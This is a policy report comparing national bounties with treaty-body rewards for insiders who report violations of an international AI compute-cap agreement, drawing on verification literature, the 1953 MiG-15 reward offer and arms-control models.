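# National bounties and treaty-body rewards for insiders who report violations of an AI agreement

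## Two ways to pay insiders for reporting violations

Governments worried about advanced artificial intelligence may one day sign an AI agreement, a treaty under which states limit or disclose some of their AI development. Each party would want to check whether the others were complying, which arms-control specialists call verification. The parties would do much of this with satellites, power meters and counts of computer chips. They could also rely on insiders, people whose jobs in a company, laboratory or ministry give them direct knowledge of an AI programme. An insider who reports a violation takes a serious personal risk, and money is one way to make that risk worth taking.

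Who should pay insiders is an open question. A rival government could offer the money on its own, or an international inspectorate that checks compliance with the agreement could offer it under rules all parties have accepted. An engineer could sell the same evidence to either, but the choice of payer may affect how much states trust the agreement and whether they sign one.

### An example treaty

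Proposals for AI agreements differ a good deal, so this report uses one example throughout, a treaty with two rules. The first is that nobody may train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. The second is that every cluster of AI chips above a small size must be at a site that the host government has declared to the inspectorate and opened to inspection.

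The numbers come from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation that wants a halt to the most ambitious AI development. The draft sets the threshold for declaration at the computing power of 16 H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already put a computation limit into treaty form. The 2025 draft goes well beyond the example, adding a middle band of supervised training runs, controls on chip factories and a ban on some research. Its cap alone is severe, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as much computation as the treaty would allow.

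Outside monitoring might not be enough to catch violations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at an optimistic but realistic rate, would take two years to reach the cap, while 1,600, worth perhaps $50 million at the same price, would take about a week. They think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A cluster of 1,600 chips could therefore break the cap within days and be too small for anyone to be confident of finding it from outside.

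That somewhat overstates the danger, since a state would hardly risk a treaty for a run that barely passes the limit. A run a hundred times larger would occupy the same 1,600 chips for two years, so a government in a hurry would have to build a larger cluster, which is easier to spot. This safety margin may not last, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls about threefold each year, and smaller clusters matter more as it falls.

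### What insiders can reveal

Remote monitoring is mainly aimed at hidden data centres, and there are known ways to evade it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) pairs each monitoring method with a way to evade it. Infrared images can show the heat from a large cluster, but builders can put the cluster underground and pump the heat into a large body of water. Energy records can reveal unusual demand, but a data centre inside a power station may escape notice.

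None of this hides the site from the people who dug it, wired it or approved the invoices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists the people who would know about an undeclared cluster. They include construction and maintenance workers, security guards, chip and energy suppliers, and finance, procurement and legal staff. Concealment can also add witnesses, because a state that wants to put a data centre under the sea may have to hire one of the few companies that have done it before.

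At a declared site, inspectors can see the chips but can't be sure what they are computing. They can roughly estimate the number of operations from an energy reading, but the chips might be running an existing model to answer customers' questions, which the example treaty permits, or training a new one past the cap. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that using power consumption to tell these uses apart would likely be hard against a well-resourced state, but perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. An engineer on the project, however, knows what the run is for.

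Under several proposals, the operator would give inspectors a log of what its chips had done, and the inspectors would test it by re-running random segments on machines they trusted. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might manage to fake results it had never computed. Doing so takes specialists, and few work at the level of the chip. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware-security researchers, including graduate students. Insiders can therefore expose an attack on the technical checks as well as the violation it was meant to hide. I think this is a stronger reason to cultivate insiders than the hope that they will replace sensors.

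The number of insiders depends partly on the violator. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. The companies had no reason to keep these teams small. A government that meant to cheat could compartmentalise the secret work so that few people knew all of it, pick loyal staff and watch them. Scher and colleagues quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model. Automation may reduce the number of insiders further, although Baker and colleagues expect that managers, builders and maintenance crews would remain. For these reasons they call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes "unclear", but they note that such programmes need no new technology.

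### A rival's offer and an inspectorate's offer

Suppose an engineer in State B learns that 1,600 chips at an undeclared site are training a model past the cap. State A may have advertised a national bounty, which is a reward that one government offers, without the other's consent, for information on the other's AI program. Or the engineer may be able to claim a treaty-body reward, which the inspectorate pays under rules that both A and B have agreed to.

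| | National bounty | Treaty-body reward |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the offer | One government | The international inspectorate |
| Who pays | That government | The inspectorate, from money the parties provide |
| Whom the offer addresses | Insiders in a rival's AI programme | Insiders in every state that has joined |
| Who receives the report | The paying government, which decides what to share | The inspectorate, which can follow it up under the treaty |
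| Whose consent it needs | None beyond the paying government's own | That of all the parties |

The last row matters in practice for the engineer. If State B has consented, it has presumably promised not to punish her, and inspectors can ask to meet her at work. If it has not, she must contact a foreign government on her own, and State B is free to treat her as a spy. Both arrangements differ from domestic reward schemes, in which a government pays for reports about companies it regulates. Most experience with paying informants comes from those schemes, so it applies only partly here.

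### How published proposals treat insiders

Rewards for citizens who expose treaty violations are an old idea in nuclear disarmament. Papers on AI agreements tend to mention money as just one item in a list.

Wasil and colleagues made an early proposal of this sort. They classed whistleblowers under national technical means. That term usually refers to a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites, but they applied it to anything a state can do without the other side's approval. They suggested that governments could offer "financial incentives for verified information", along with secure channels and legal support. Read literally, this allows a national bounty. However, their precedent was a domestic programme, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that their information brings in. They also saw that a determined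 state could stop its employees from contacting anyone, and proposed regular in-person interviews as a remedy. Such interviews need the other state's permission, so they belong to a cooperative scheme.

Scher and Thiergart focus on keeping whistleblowers safe. In their entry on whistleblower programmes, they propose guarantees of asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, but do not mention payment. They judged that states could have such programmes running in under a year, while many of the hardware-based methods they reviewed would need several years of research.

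Baker and colleagues describe the most detailed mechanism. The state under inspection would regularly send relevant employees to a building secured by the inspectors. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit could not give a whistleblower away. Inside, an employee could read her employer's declarations about her own work and say whether they were true. Without seeing a declaration, she might not realize that something she knows contradicts it. The two sides would agree on the questions beforehand to limit leaks of trade secrets. Baker and colleagues list financial rewards and asylum among the incentives, and suggest paying only when someone can independently confirm the allegation, to discourage invented accusations.

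They treat espionage as a separate method that is more adversarial and whose findings third parties would struggle to check. They note that a whistleblower programme could run without the inspected state's cooperation but would lose practices such as the regular interviews. Such a programme would roughly amount to a national bounty. They do not settle whether the inspector should be a rival state or a third party, though they think the inspected state may find it easier to trust a third party's good faith.

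*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements and how states might check compliance with them. Whistleblowing is one of the verification methods it covers, according to a newsletter from the AI Whistleblower Initiative. The think tank IAPS, which had two contributors to the work, describes the paper's technical and political assumptions as pessimistic.

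The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives insiders the strongest legal protection. Its Article X covers employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report in good faith. States may not retaliate against them, confidentiality contracts cannot bind them, and governments must offer them and their families asylum or humanitarian protection. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the treaty. By contrast, Scher and colleagues write, the nuclear inspection system encourages internal reporting but does nothing to protect an informant from her own government.

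The draft is less settled on payment. Article X promises "incentives" without specifying an amount or a fund. The commentary on the research ban suggests that states could offer whistleblowers money as well as asylum. The commentary on Article X is more cautious, describing payment as a possible addition that others might see as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". The draft also does not clearly separate the two payers. A whistleblower may report either to the coalition of member states or to a single government, and the inspectorate must pass everything it receives to both the United States and China. A Chinese engineer who wrote to the inspectorate would therefore be informing both Washington and Beijing. A separate clause protects her identity except where disclosure is strictly necessary, but the contents of her report could still identify her.

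*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes a national office, not an international one, and gives payment a central place. It recommends rewards at or above the SEC's 10 to 30%. It also recommends opening S visas, which the United States grants to informants, to AI whistleblowers abroad, partly to detect export control violations outside US territory. Beri and Baker add that an international programme could deter states from cheating on an AI agreement by making discovery more likely.

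Their formula would need changing for that purpose, because a percentage reward depends on a fine, and a state that breaks a treaty may never pay one. The penalties in the draft by Scher and colleagues are extra monitoring, the surrender of hardware and sanctions, none of which raises money for a reward. Either payer would probably have to set the reward in advance and fund it from another source.

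### What exists today

No AI treaty with an inspectorate is in force. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not yet exist. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), which looks for lessons in the methods of the UN's nuclear inspectors, still describes AI verification as something for the future. Talks between the two leading AI powers are at a much earlier stage. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Beijing had not said whether it would accept when *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the offer the next day.

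No government appears to have publicly offered money for information on a rival's AI developers, though secret payments would leave no public trace. The United States has gone as far as naming companies. Stan (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that three US security agencies had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three others of large-scale distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another.

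The public reward most similar to a treaty bounty concerns hacking. In October 2026 the State Department offered $10 million for the whereabouts of Zhang Yu, a Chinese company director under indictment in the United States, whom US officials accuse of stealing data for the Chinese government (Greig, 2026, *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker*). A bounty under the example treaty would instead pay someone still working in a foreign programme for information about what it was doing.

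## The case for national reward offers

A national bounty needs no other state's consent, so State A can offer one quickly. During the Korean War, the United States offered enemy pilots cash for a Soviet-built jet. According to Friedman's history of the campaign, *Operation Moolah*, the UN Command's psychological warfare committee approved the plan on 1 April 1953 and radio stations were broadcasting the offer before the end of the month, though Washington had been considering the idea since the previous year. An inspectorate would need a treaty, a budget and staff before it could pay anyone. A national bounty could start during treaty negotiations, when State A most wants to know which chip clusters State B already has. Without that knowledge, A would struggle to check B's first declaration.

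Cost is unlikely to stop governments from offering rewards. The State Department (2024) reports that Rewards for Justice, its programme for buying information on security threats, has paid over $250 million to more than 125 people since 1984, or roughly $2 million each. That total would buy about 8,000 H100 chips at the 2025 price in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A standing offer also costs very little until someone brings useful information.

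A government can also give an informant a home. An inspectorate has no territory, so it would have to ask a member state to take her in. The government can also keep her report to itself, whereas the inspectorate in the draft by Scher and colleagues would have to share it with both Washington and Beijing. If she deals with a single foreign government, she has to trust only that government to be discreet.

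### What the insider weighs

None of this helps State A unless the offer changes somebody's decision. Suppose the engineer in State B is thinking of telling State A about the 1,600 undeclared chips. A simple model of her choice is its expected value, which weights each gain or loss by its probability:

expected value = qR + M − cL

R is the reward, and q is the chance that State A pays it. M is the value the insider places on reporting for its own sake, perhaps because she thinks the training run is dangerous. L is the penalty if State B catches her, and c is the chance that it does. She reports if the total is above zero.

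Some invented figures show how the terms trade off. Suppose the reward is $5 million, with an even chance of payment. Reporting has a moral value to the insider of $1 million, and prison would be as bad as losing $20 million, with a one-in-five chance of capture. The total is 2.5 + 1 − 4, or minus $0.5 million, so she keeps quiet. State A could change her mind by raising the reward above $6 million. It could instead raise the chance of payment to 80%, which would bring the total to plus $1 million. Halving the risk of capture would do even more, equivalent to adding $4 million to the original reward.

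State A can therefore influence her decision in several ways. It sets R outright, and it can raise q by publishing clear rules and paying promptly. It can lower c by giving her a secure way to make contact, and lower L by offering her family residence, if they can get out. State B controls most of the rest through its police and courts. M depends largely on her own views, and it may be negative if she sees reporting as a betrayal.

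The model works less well when the penalty is death. No Kum-sok, the North Korean pilot who eventually delivered a jet, told Friedman that he had faced an 80% chance of failure and had prepared to die. Assuming success guaranteed payment, a pilot who cared only about money would have needed 0.2R to exceed 0.8L, which means valuing the reward at more than four times his own life. At such odds, the decision has to depend mainly on the moral term. No Kum-sok thought a guarantee of freedom and a job in America would have worked better than cash. An AI engineer who can travel abroad or send a file safely may face much better odds, and then the size of the reward matters more.

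### How many insiders have to be willing

State A does not need to persuade most insiders, since one good report may be enough. If each of n insiders reports with probability p, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1−p)^n. The chance of at least one report is therefore

1 − (1−p)^n

If each of 50 insiders has a 2% chance (p) of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is 64%. If p is 5%, it is 92%. The bounty adds the difference between these figures and the chance without it. If 1% of insiders would have reported unpaid, State A already had a 39% chance of hearing from at least one of the 50, and a bounty that doubles p raises that to 64%. These values of p are illustrative, and nobody knows the true value for AI insiders.

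If the 2% chance is per year and the run lasts two years, the formula gives 87%. That is probably too high, because the people most willing to report will tend to do so early, and those left in the second year will be more reluctant.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the 50 insiders work for the same government, which has vetted them all by the same method. They also hear the same rumours about whether State A pays, and a single blocked website could cut them all off. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the vetting has worked so well that nobody would ever report, and that otherwise each insider has a 4% chance of reporting. The average is still 2%, but the chance of at least one report drops from 64% to 44%. If there is instead an 80% chance that the vetting has worked, and each insider otherwise has a 10% chance of reporting, the average is again 2%, but the chance of at least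 one report is only 20%. Adding insiders would hardly raise that figure, since it cannot exceed the chance that the vetting failed.

Each insider might also leave the risk to a colleague, in which case p falls as the team grows. State A could counter this by paying the first informant more, as the United States did in Korea.

### Operation Moolah

General Mark Clark, the UN commander in Korea, promised $50,000 to any pilot who delivered a working combat jet, and another $50,000 to the first who did. He also promised asylum and, on request, secrecy. He most wanted the Soviet-built MiG-15 fighter. According to Friedman, two bombers dropped more than a million leaflets along the Yalu River, on North Korea's border with China, on the night of 26 April 1953. Aircraft dropped another half-million over two airfields in May, and fourteen radio stations broadcast the offer in Korean, Chinese and Russian.

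None of the pilots came before the armistice of 27 July. On 21 September, No landed a MiG-15 at Kimpo, near Seoul, and said he had never heard of the reward. The Daily Tar Heel (1953) printed his denial three days later. The denial is plausible. *The US Failed to Capture a MiG-15* (2026) explains that North Korea's MiG pilots were flying from Manchuria and never saw the leaflets. No also said that his squadron had no radio at the time and that North Korea punished reading an enemy leaflet with death. One mistake about where the pilots lived put nearly all of them out of reach at once, and the detection formula leaves out this kind of correlated failure.

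According to a footnote in the State Department's published copy of Cutler (1953), *Memorandum in re Surrendered MIG, Sept. 20/53*, a note by President Eisenhower's national security adviser, however, the pilot asked for both asylum and the reward when he landed. Both versions may be true. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Story of the MiG-15bis on Display*, No learned of the money shortly after landing, so he could have asked for it then. In any case, he had been planning to escape since he entered the naval academy at 17, and the offer probably had no effect on his decision.

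The leaflet's route over the Yellow Sea might have got a defecting pilot killed. No told Friedman that American fighters, whose pilots had no instructions for escorting a defector, could easily have shot down any MiG on that course. He said he would have ignored the route even if he had read the leaflet. State A would have to plan the means of contact as carefully as the size of the reward.

#### Whether it disrupted enemy flying

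Some of the planners hoped instead that the enemy, fearing defections, would ground its best pilots or watch them so closely that they flew badly. Clark's psychological warfare chief told reporters that he did not expect to see a single MiG.

The army unit behind the leaflets later claimed that the enemy had grounded its MiGs for eight days after the offer, and had flown 21% fewer sorties in May and June than in the 60 days before the offer. According to a 1958 British paper that Friedman reproduces, the US Fifth Air Force shot down 13.6% of the MiGs it met in the 90 days after the offer, compared with 4.4% in the 90 days before. Its commander gave psychological warfare half the credit.

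But other things changed at the same time. Friedman notes that weather might explain the eight days, and that American jets had begun to besiege the MiG bases and shoot down aircraft as they took off or landed. The Soviet Union was also withdrawing its pilots from Manchuria in late April and early May, which left the flying to less experienced Chinese and North Korean crews. That alone could account for much of the rise in losses. One small piece of direct evidence supports the planners' theory. *Lt. No* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012) reports that the leaflets helped trigger a security investigation of No, so his superiors evidently knew of the offer even if he did not. Two officers vouched for him and he went on flying.

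The offer may well have spread some suspicion, but these figures cannot show how much. Suspicion might slow a secret AI project, or make a government less willing to start one, but State A would still be unable to verify whether such a project existed.

#### Who paid and who suffered

The United States did pay, after some hesitation. Eisenhower's advisers wanted to honour the offer and he agreed, but officials then looked for a way to keep the payment out of public view. Smith (1953), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, proposed having the pilot turn it down on the ground that he had acted from conviction. Allison (1953), the ambassador in Tokyo, objected in *The Ambassador in Japan (Allison) to the Department of State* that going back on the reward would look like "welching on US commitment". No learned the terms more than eight months after landing.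 The $100,000 would go into a trust whose principal he could not touch, and he would get $5,000 at once and $250 a month. He did not know what a trust fund was, and for two days he refused to sign. An insider who reads this history today has some reason to lower q, although the government did keep its promise in the end.

North Korea punished others for No's defection. It had decreed in 1952 that it would execute the relatives of defectors. No's mother was already safe in the South, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he later heard from another defector that the regime had executed No's best friend, who knew of the plan, and six officers, including the commander of No's air division. An offer of residence to the pilot's immediate family would have saved none of them. Eisenhower expected such reprisals to keep other pilots from defecting. In a letter that the State Department's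 Office of the Historian published as *The President to the Under Secretary of State (Smith)* (1953), he doubted that this defection would encourage any more.

#### What he reported about the armistice

Clark made his offer in wartime to obtain an aircraft, and he had no agreement with North Korea to verify. By the time No landed, an armistice barred both sides from reinforcing their air forces, and No reported that the North was violating this ban. He had seen at least 80 partly crated jets heading south on railway flatcars, according to Time's *International*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the plane he arrived in was one of 16 that the North had smuggled in by rail.

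American radar had already picked up the movement of aircraft. The Daily Tar Heel quoted the US air commander in Korea as saying he had known of it a week earlier. The pilot added details of how the planes had arrived and roughly how many there were, and reported a political officer's remark that the North had signed the armistice only to improve its military position. An AI insider could add similar detail to a satellite image of an unexplained building.

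The UN Command then had to convince others. On 12 October it asked the neutral commission that supervised the armistice to investigate. *Communist Air Force* (The Press, 1953) reported this as the first official charge of its kind. Inspectors reached one North Korean airfield and saw camouflaged jets, but their hosts refused to let them examine the aircraft or the flight records. Each side had nominated half of the commission's members, and they could not agree on a joint report. State A might likewise learn through a bounty that State B was cheating and still be unable to prove it to anyone else.

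By then Washington had cancelled the reward for further MiGs. It also offered to return the one it had, saying No had surrendered it after the armistice. Eisenhower worried that neutral countries would accuse the United States of breaking the spirit of the armistice. A government that had signed an AI treaty might feel the same pressure, since its rival could treat its bounty as spying.

### Rewards written into American law

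Two years later, Congress set more careful terms in the *Atomic Weapons Rewards Act of 1955*. The act offered up to $500,000 for original information about an atomic weapon, or the plutonium or enriched uranium for one, that someone had smuggled into the United States or made there illegally. A board of five officials decided who qualified, the president had to approve any reward of $50,000 or more, and the money came through the Director of Central Intelligence. The government could also admit a foreign informant and her immediate family as permanent residents despite the usual immigration rules. These terms addressed both the insider's reward for reporting and the penalty she might face for it.

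The law remains in the U.S. Code, as amended in 1974, and now also covers illegal exports and conspiracies. The attorney general decides who gets paid, and no court may review the decision. The maximum reward is still $500,000, although consumer prices have risen roughly twelvefold since 1955.

This law is a useful model for the terms of an AI bounty, but it has little to do with verifying what a rival does at home. It would pay nothing to a foreign physicist who reported a secret bomb programme in her own country, unless the weapon or material was bound for the United States or had come from there. An AI version would also need a different test for payment, because federal agents can confirm a tip about plutonium in New York by seizing it, but they cannot seize a training run in State B. The test would have to name some other proof, such as satellite images that match the informant's description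 of the site, or an inspection that finds the chips.

Rewards for Justice does look abroad, with a standing offer of up to $5 million for information that disrupts the finances of people who support North Korea in certain ways, including weapons proliferation. VOA's *North Korea Ship-to-Ship Transfers*, a US government editorial, applies the offer to ships that help the country evade UN Security Council limits on its exports. Other American rewards concern individuals. CyberScoop reported a $7 million reward for Sim Hyon-sop, whom prosecutors accuse of running a tobacco-smuggling scheme for North Korea, and the $10 million offer for Zhang Yu, the accused Chinese hacker, is another. Finding a suspect is police work and would reveal little about whether a state was keeping a treaty.

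The sanctions offer comes closer to verification, because the United States is paying for evidence that a state has broken an international rule. But North Korea never accepted that rule and has no obligation to allow an inspection when a tip arrives. The $250 million total is also a poor guide to results here, because the programme began by targeting terrorism and the figure covers every kind of target.

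Even so, the sanctions offer suggests that a national bounty might work best for people who know about a violation but don't live under the government responsible. Shipping agents, brokers and bank staff abroad can know about an illegal cargo. They run less risk of capture than an official in Pyongyang, so a moderate reward may be enough for them. An AI programme also deals with such people, including chip resellers, freight companies and foreign building contractors. They could report that 1,600 chips had gone to a site missing from State B's declaration, which would expose a breach of the second rule in the example treaty. Few of them would know what the chips were computing, so State A would still need someone like the engineer, who lives within reach of State B's police, to provide evidence that a run had passed the 10²⁴ cap.

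## The case that national offers look like spying and feed an arms race

State A may be offering its bounty only to get evidence about the 1,600 undeclared chips, but State B cannot know that. B sees a foreign government offering its engineers money to talk about secret work, which is also how intelligence services recruit spies. B might respond by letting fewer people know about its largest training runs and by keeping those people from travelling. State A would then get fewer reports and lose ordinary clues from conferences, published papers and visits. A could not rule out a hidden run, so it might assume that one exists and speed up its own work. B would see this and do the same. Both could end up further from a working treaty than if A had never advertised the bounty.

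There is fairly good evidence that a government would treat such an offer as spying, and that governments restrict their AI staff. There is little evidence on whether a reward offer would cause those restrictions, and even less on whether it would make either state build AI faster.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this kind of trap a security dilemma. Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that states have no world government to protect them, and that the policies that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later assessment of his article, describes his "spiral model", in which states that seek only security still push each other into competition and worsen their relations.

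Jervis also described conditions that make the dilemma milder. He started from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players would gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Cooperation is more likely when cheating can do little harm and brings the cheater little gain, and when each player expects the other to cooperate. It also helps if defence has the advantage over attack, and if defensive measures look different from offensive ones.

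A national bounty does badly on that last condition because an offer meant to catch treaty violations and an offer meant to steal technology both consist of a sum of money and a secure way to make contact. State B's response is just as ambiguous. A government would cut its access lists and hold its engineers' passports whether it was hiding a forbidden run or protecting legal research from thieves.

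The harm a violation could do is harder to judge. If a single secret training run could give State B a lasting lead, State A can't safely wait for proof, but it can tolerate more doubt if it could catch up within a few months.

### How much monitoring can reveal

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why states often refuse the monitoring that might get them out of the dilemma. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, which they call the transparency requirement. It must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, which they call the security requirement. Sometimes no amount of monitoring meets both requirements, and then the states make no deal.

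Their model has one state that monitors (State A here) and another that might arm (State B). In each round, A either offers B a settlement or takes a costly action, such as sanctions, an attack or a build-up of its own. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to arm in secret. Arming costs B k and succeeds within the round with probability λ, in which case everyone finds out. If it does not succeed, A still detects the attempt with probability τ.

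In what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, B admits nobody and A relies on its own satellites and spies. Leaving aside the discount they apply to future rounds, B will keep such a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race. A can offer B up to S for complying, and can withdraw it if A learns that B has cheated. The term in square brackets is the chance that A learns of the cheating. G is how much better off B would be with its new weapon than under the punishment for cheating.

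With invented values of S = 10, G = 40, k = 1 and λ = 20%, the temptation on the right-hand side is 7. State A then needs a detection rate of at least 62.5% to deter cheating. The 50 insiders in the earlier example gave a 64% chance of at least one report, which would be just enough if A had no other source.

The model therefore gives some support to national bounties. Coe and Vaynman count recruiting spies among the means that A can use without B's cooperation, so a bounty that worked would raise τ and might make a treaty possible without inspectors. The Washington and London naval treaties are a precedent. They limited large warships between the world wars and had no provision for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty expected to hear of a new battleship before long "from one source or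 another".

The same governments failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies. Factories could switch from civilian to military planes, so only intrusive inspections would have given much assurance. Britain also feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material had become. AI falls somewhere between battleships and aircraft. A large data centre is easy to spot, like a battleship, but its chips can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next.

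### An engineer with two things to sell

According to Coe and Vaynman, transparency and security conflict most where the activity being limited shares a site with other secrets. In an AI programme, evidence of a violation and other secrets may be on the same laptop. An engineer who can prove that a run has passed the 10²⁴ cap may also be able to copy the model's design, its training code or the finished model. Linwei Ding, then an engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

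State B's designs would help State A in a race whether or not B had broken the treaty. Knowing B's methods, A would also lose less if the treaty collapsed, so B would have more reason to doubt that A would keep to it. Coe and Vaynman treat A's unilateral spying as fixed. A bounty would change it, and might give A the technology as well as warning of a violation. Even the location of an undeclared cluster would help an air force target it.

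State A could publish narrower terms, offering to pay for the location of a computing cluster or the size of a training run but refusing to accept code. Similar limits on what inspectors could learn helped produce the 1987 treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections at almost any missile facility, then decided they could not accept Soviet inspectors at their own facilities on the same terms. They later devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of the other missiles.

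That solution worked because the Soviet Union could agree to the procedure beforehand. State B cannot watch the engineer hand over her files, and would have to trust A's claim that it had deleted the code. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that would report only whether a state was complying, which is roughly the idea behind a treaty-body reward. But they warn that a state might doubt the monitor's impartiality or expect its adversary's spies to infiltrate the monitor.

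### What countermeasures do to the odds

A successful offer makes each insider more willing to report, but it may leave State A with fewer insiders to hear from. Suppose 50 people know about the forbidden run, and each has a 2% chance of reporting without a public offer. The offer raises that chance to 3%, but State B then restricts full knowledge of the project to 15 people.

| Situation | Insiders | Chance that each reports | Chance of at least one report |
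|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 50 | 2% | 64% |
| Offer, no reaction from B | 50 | 3% | 78% |
| Offer, B cuts the team | 15 | 3% | 37% |
| No offer, B cuts the team anyway | 20 | 2% | 33% |

If B reacts to the offer by cutting the team from 50 to 15, A's chance of hearing anything falls from 64% to 37%. A 37% chance is too low to deter cheating in the numerical version of Coe and Vaynman's model. A cut to 33 people would be enough to cancel the whole benefit of the offer. With 15 insiders, A would have to raise each one's chance of reporting to about 6.5% to get back to 64%.

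The last row of the table changes the conclusion. A government that meant to break a treaty would want a small team even if no one offered a reward. If B would have cut the number to 20 anyway, the offer slightly raises A's chance, from 33% to 37%. Whether the offer helps A therefore depends on how much of B's secrecy it causes.

Secrecy also hampers State B, because 15 people may struggle to do the work of 50. If the bounty forces B to train its model more slowly, A benefits even when nobody reports. B's access lists also wouldn't cover its foreign suppliers.

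Countermeasures can also make the remaining insiders less willing to report. In the earlier example, a reward above $6 million would have persuaded the engineer to report. If closer surveillance doubled her chance of capture, A would need to offer more than $14 million.

### How secrecy turns into suspicion

Fewer reports would be a smaller problem if State A recognised that it knew less. Suppose A initially sees a 30% chance that B is running a forbidden project, and that nobody sends false reports. If a real project would produce a report 64% of the time, hearing nothing should lower A's estimate to about 13%. If the rate is only 37%, it should lower the estimate to about 21%.

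A may also treat the new secrecy as a sign of guilt. If it judges that a cheating government is twice as likely as an honest one to impose such controls, its estimate of the chance of cheating after the same silence is 35%, higher than where it began. A's analysts should allow for secrecy that their own offer provoked, because an honest government would also have reason to protect its designs, but they might not manage to.

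American officials made a mistake of this kind over Iraq. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War because he feared for his life and his regime. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the security office that both hid his weapons programmes and ran his personal protection. Iraq had suspended those programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The intelligence agencies' judgement in 2002 rested almost entirely on presumption, and the invasion followed in 2003.

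They had some reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had concealed much of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. The case shows how much an insider can reveal and how badly outsiders can misread a government that fears spies.

It is less clear that State A would respond by building faster. AI companies already have commercial reasons to train larger models, and a few lost reports may add little to those reasons. Suspicion would probably do more damage once a treaty was in force. By then the cap would have stopped the open race, but A might withdraw because it could no longer tell whether B was racing in secret.

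### How governments guard their AI staff

China already restricts foreign travel by the people a foreign bounty would most need to reach. Some leading researchers have faced limits for years, according to *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, an article in the Slovenian magazine Monitor. Since early 2026, the limits have also covered top AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that in September officials began telling some executives at AI and chip companies that their spouses and children needed Beijing's permission for even a short trip abroad. An offer of residence abroad is worth much less to an engineer whose family cannot leave.

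China's new border rules took effect on 15 September 2026. If a citizen commits a crime abroad that endangers national security, the government can bar them from leaving China again for six months to three years after they return, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). It can also stop people from leaving if they break technology trade rules in a way that threatens industrial or technological security. Someone who had sold secrets to a foreign government would risk harsher punishment than a travel ban, but the rules show how closely Beijing now connects travel with the loss of technology.

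The timing of these measures could suggest that they were a reaction to American spying. On 8 September, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said publicly that the United States was spying on China more broadly. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026) reported that he considered information held by Chinese AI, semiconductor and biotechnology companies a proper subject for intelligence. The border rules took effect a week after his statement.

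But China had announced them about six weeks before they took effect, so they cannot have been a response to his speech. The family restrictions did become public afterwards, but Bloomberg linked the officials' growing concern to Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, which Beijing forced Meta to undo. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) placed the border rules in the context of months of each country accusing the other of stealing its technology. Beijing seems to fear losing engineers and inventions to foreign companies at least as much as it fears spies, and would probably have imposed most of these controls even if no one had publicly appealed to informants.

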